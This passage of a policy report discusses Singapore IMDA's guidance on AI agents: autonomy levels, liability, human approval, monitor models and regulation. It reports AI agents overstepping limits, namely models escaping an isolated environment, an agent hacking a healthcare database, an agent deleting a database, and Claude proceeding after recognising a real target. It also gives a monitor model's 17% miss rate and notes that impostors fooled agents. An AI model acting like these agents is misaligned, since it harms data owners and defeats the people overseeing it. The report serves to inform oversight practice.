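One of IMDA's case studies goes much further. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that sets which employee records the agent can use and the most it can pay out in total. The agent never receives salaries or bank details, only reference numbers, so a planted instruction can't make it reveal a salary. Secure hardware blocks any action outside the limits, but a wrong payment within them might still go through.

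The second part is human accountability. Senior managers should decide what agents may be used for, product teams should test and monitor them, and security teams should look for ways to attack them. When an outside vendor is involved, IMDA tells companies to check how the contract divides responsibility and to reconsider the project if there are gaps. A small firm on a $200-a-month plan will find many gaps and cannot renegotiate, so it can only give the agent less access or not use it.

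Technical controls come third. IMDA wants companies to test an agent's whole run, not just its final answer, and to repeat the tests because the same request can lead to different actions. Companies should then release the agent gradually and keep monitoring it. GovTech, the government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for use on lower-risk systems and without any MCP connectors.

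Testing can reveal problems that nobody would have written a rule against. The government and Google jointly tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application didn't need. Its logged reasoning suggested that it sometimes considered these details relevant, or assumed that it had to pass on everything it had received.

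The last part concerns users. Companies should tell people that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents also need training, partly so that they can still do the job if the agent fails. IMDA is concerned that agents will take over the entry-level tasks that new staff learn from. This could weaken supervision, because someone who has never configured a server would struggle to judge whether to approve an agent's changes to one.

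### Choosing a level of autonomy

IMDA separates what an agent can do from how much it decides for itself. A coding agent that decides for itself which files to search, but can't change any of them, has a lot of autonomy and few powers. If it could edit any file but needed approval for each step, it would have wide powers and little autonomy. A company can therefore reduce the risk by limiting an agent's powers or its autonomy, and limits on powers don't take up anyone's time once they are in place.

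IMDA uses four levels of human involvement, drawn from the five in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang published through the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. The paper names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA leaves out the consultant level, where the agent takes the lead but asks the user for advice and preferences along the way.

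| IMDA's level | What the person does | How Dana's travel assistant would work |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every action | It asks before each search, booking and email |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over at any time | It asks before any payment or email |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in after a failure | It asks only before spending more than $400 |
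| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may check afterwards | It books everything and sends her a summary |

To choose a level, a company should consider how bad a mistake would be and how likely it is. A mistake is worse if the agent can access sensitive data or take actions that are hard to undo, and more likely if the task is complicated or exposes the agent to untrusted material. IMDA adds that some jobs don't suit agents at all, and ordinary software with fixed steps would do them better.

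Dayos, a business software company, applied this approach to its IT helpdesk. It scored each type of request by how serious an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. The remaining 10%, including security changes and updates to live systems, are off limits to the agent.

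Setting levels by task makes more sense than choosing one for the whole agent, but it is hard to judge which errors can be undone. Dayos puts password resets in its first category, where it says errors cause no lasting damage. If an agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can change it back, but it can't take back any files the impostor has copied in the meantime. Impostors did fool agents in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment.

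### Levels and liability

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) proposes using levels like these to help decide who pays when an agent causes harm. The proposal is based on British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives in self-driving mode, and responsibility moves to the companies behind the system.

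Soder and colleagues propose five levels for agents. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and liability stays largely with the user. At levels 3 and 4, liability begins to move to the developer and to the company that built the model into a product. At level 5, where the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, those companies bear most of it. They also suggest copying the British insurance arrangement, in which the insurer compensates the victim promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible.

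The proposal suits Dana, who can't see how her assistant makes its choices. It works less well when users set the level of autonomy themselves. In Britain, a car counts as self-driving only if the government has authorised it, but a programmer can switch off a coding agent's approvals in a menu, even halfway through a job. If switching them off moved liability to the agent's developer, users would gain protection by being less careful. Contracts like Anysphere's currently put the liability on the user instead.

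It would probably be fairer to look at who chose the level. The freight broker, not the model's developer, decided to let its agent log in to websites unattended. But a company that sells an agent to consumers with approvals switched off by default has made the choice for them. The levels may be most useful as a guide for courts on how much care to expect from each party, given what it could control, which is partly how Soder and colleagues intend them.

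### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, 2025) would rule out the top level of autonomy altogether. Its scale measures how much of a program the model controls. At the bottom, the model only produces text. Higher up, it chooses which tools to use and, at a later level, when to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code.

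They reviewed agent products and research, and compared the benefits and risks at each level of autonomy. Some benefits grow with autonomy, because an agent that needs less guidance can help with more. The risks to people grow too, since errors build on one another and the user has fewer chances to notice them. They worry most about safety, because an agent with complete freedom to write and run code could override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control.

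Whether the proposal would ban coding agents depends on how "fully autonomous" is defined. Mitchell and colleagues define it as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels mentions only creating and running new code, which coding agents do routinely. The proposal would ban this large and popular class of products under the table's definition, but the stricter definition would allow a coding agent confined to a sealed test machine.

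Defenders of autonomy can reply that an agent's environment matters more than its level of autonomy. A closely supervised agent with production credentials can do much more harm than an unattended one on a machine with no network connection and no real data. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a developer can build a very capable agent that still defers to its user. IMDA considers it impractical for people to oversee every agent continuously at scale, so a rule that depends on constant supervision may achieve less than intended.

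The July 2026 attack weakens the first of these replies, because OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment. Mitchell and colleagues are persuasive about agents with strong hacking skills, which may be able to escape in the same way. Their case is weaker for an agent that writes a script to sort invoices, because having a person approve each line would slow the work and add very little safety.

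### Can people check an agent's work?

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take about 2.8 hours. If only 10 are irreversible, checking just those would take a little over three minutes.

IMDA therefore recommends approval at selected points, such as before irreversible or high-stakes actions, when the agent does something unusual, or above a limit the user has set. Reviewers could use the time saved to check those actions more carefully. Twenty seconds is hardly enough to judge a change to a live database, but a reviewer could spend ten minutes on each of the 10 irreversible actions and finish in 100 minutes.

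This works only if the right 10 actions reach the reviewer. PocketOS's agent wrote that it had assumed its deletion would affect only test data, so it might not have flagged the action as serious. Attaching the approval to the tool is safer, because every deletion then waits for a person, whatever the model has concluded. Similarly, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files freely but needs approval to edit them or run commands. Approval for a command can be permanent, which reduces interruptions, but CodeBuddy asks again if something suspicious is added to an approved command.

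#### What people do in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. With experience, users seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong.

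That may be a reasonable way to supervise a programming tool, because programmers can usually undo a change to their code. It would not have helped at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible. At that rate, 500 actions would include four that needed careful review. A model classified each action, so the estimate could miss irreversible actions that look reversible.

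Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users granted 93% of the approval requests they received. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that the users were careless.

IMDA suggests watching for reviewers who rarely reject anything or who answer very quickly. But the rejection rate is hard to interpret, because if one request in 100 is bad, a perfect reviewer rejects 1% of requests, the same as someone who rejects that many at random. A company would learn more by occasionally inserting a request it knows is bad and checking whether the reviewer rejects it.

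Better evidence on whether reviewers catch errors comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%. Rating a scan is different from approving a command, and the wrong suggestions may have been on harder images, but the result supports IMDA's advice to use reviewers who know the subject. It also suggests that expertise alone won't be enough.

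Another model can do some of the checking. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a separate model reviews actions before they run. When Anthropic tested this model on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it missed 17%. It may still be better than a tired person who approves everything, but that miss rate is too high for actions like deleting a database. IMDA also recommends some human review, and says an agent should stop by default if nobody is available to approve a sensitive action.

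### Agents that refuse illegal orders

Approval doesn't help when the person giving it wants the agent to break the law. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design agents to refuse to break the law even when their users order it. They call an agent that would obey such an order an "AI henchman". They are especially concerned about governments, where obedient agents could replace officials who check those in power by refusing unlawful orders.

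They also want the law to give agents duties of their own, but not rights. This would help with the problem of intent in the Hugging Face attack, because a court could ask whether the agent itself had broken the law.

In the freight broker's case, a law-following agent would have stopped at the trucking company's login page.

The first difficulty is that the law is often unclear. Two courts disagreed about Perplexity's shopping assistant, for example. An agent would turn down a lot of legitimate work if it refused whenever the law was in doubt, but it would act like an aggressive lawyer if it went ahead whenever it had an argument that its action was legal.

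An agent may also have the facts wrong. Anthropic mistakenly told Claude that a real target was part of a simulation, and a dishonest user could say the same on purpose.

Someone also has to decide which laws the duty covers. Few people want an agent that helps a repressive government enforce its censorship rules, or one that refuses to book a taxi because the driver might speed. Limiting the duty to serious crimes would avoid many of these problems, but it would exclude most breaches of contract and many ordinary torts.

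Finally, developers would have to train models to behave this way, and training doesn't guarantee that they will. Claude recognised in writing that its target was real and still carried on. Refusal is therefore useful alongside limits on access, particularly against users with bad intentions, but it can't replace those limits.

### What vendors disclose

IMDA tells companies to ask vendors what their agents can do and how they handle data. Public information about agents' safety is limited. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an academic survey published in February, examined 30 prominent agents and found no published internal safety test results for 25 and no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

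The last figure matters most to a deployer. Many vendors rely on the safety report for the underlying model, but tests by Qu, Zhang and colleagues showed that the same model can behave very differently in different products. A vendor may have run tests without publishing them. A large customer might get the results by asking, but a small one probably has to run its own tests.

In October 2026, Singapore's government released a starter kit to help firms test AI agents. It covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). The government also announced an accreditation scheme for companies that test AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*).

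### From guidance to rules

Nobody has published figures on how many companies follow the framework. IMDA includes 14 case studies from companies and government bodies, but in most of them the organisation is describing its own good practice. Some of that practice is older than the framework. GovTech, for example, began its rollout in October 2025.

Members of Singapore's parliament have repeatedly asked when the guidance will become binding. In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), named no trigger, but said that companies should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. This is firmer than the framework, which gives such actions as examples of what a company might choose to check. In July, MDDI (2026) said that the need for regulation depends on the harm and on whether existing laws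 deal with it.

In August, another member asked what standard of care applies to companies that deploy agents. MDDI (2026) restated the framework's principles and referred him to the July answer. A court hearing a negligence claim would therefore have to set the standard itself, though it could treat the framework as evidence of what a careful company does.

The government's position has since shifted slightly. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) reports that in October, after an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian healthcare database, a minister said that existing rules apply to agents but that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them. A month later, new safeguards and standards were still in development, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026).

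Banks will probably face firmer expectations first. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, issued AI risk guidelines in October that cover all financial institutions and take effect on 7 October 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). They make institutions responsible for managing the risks of AI they buy from others. The regulator plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance, as *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports.
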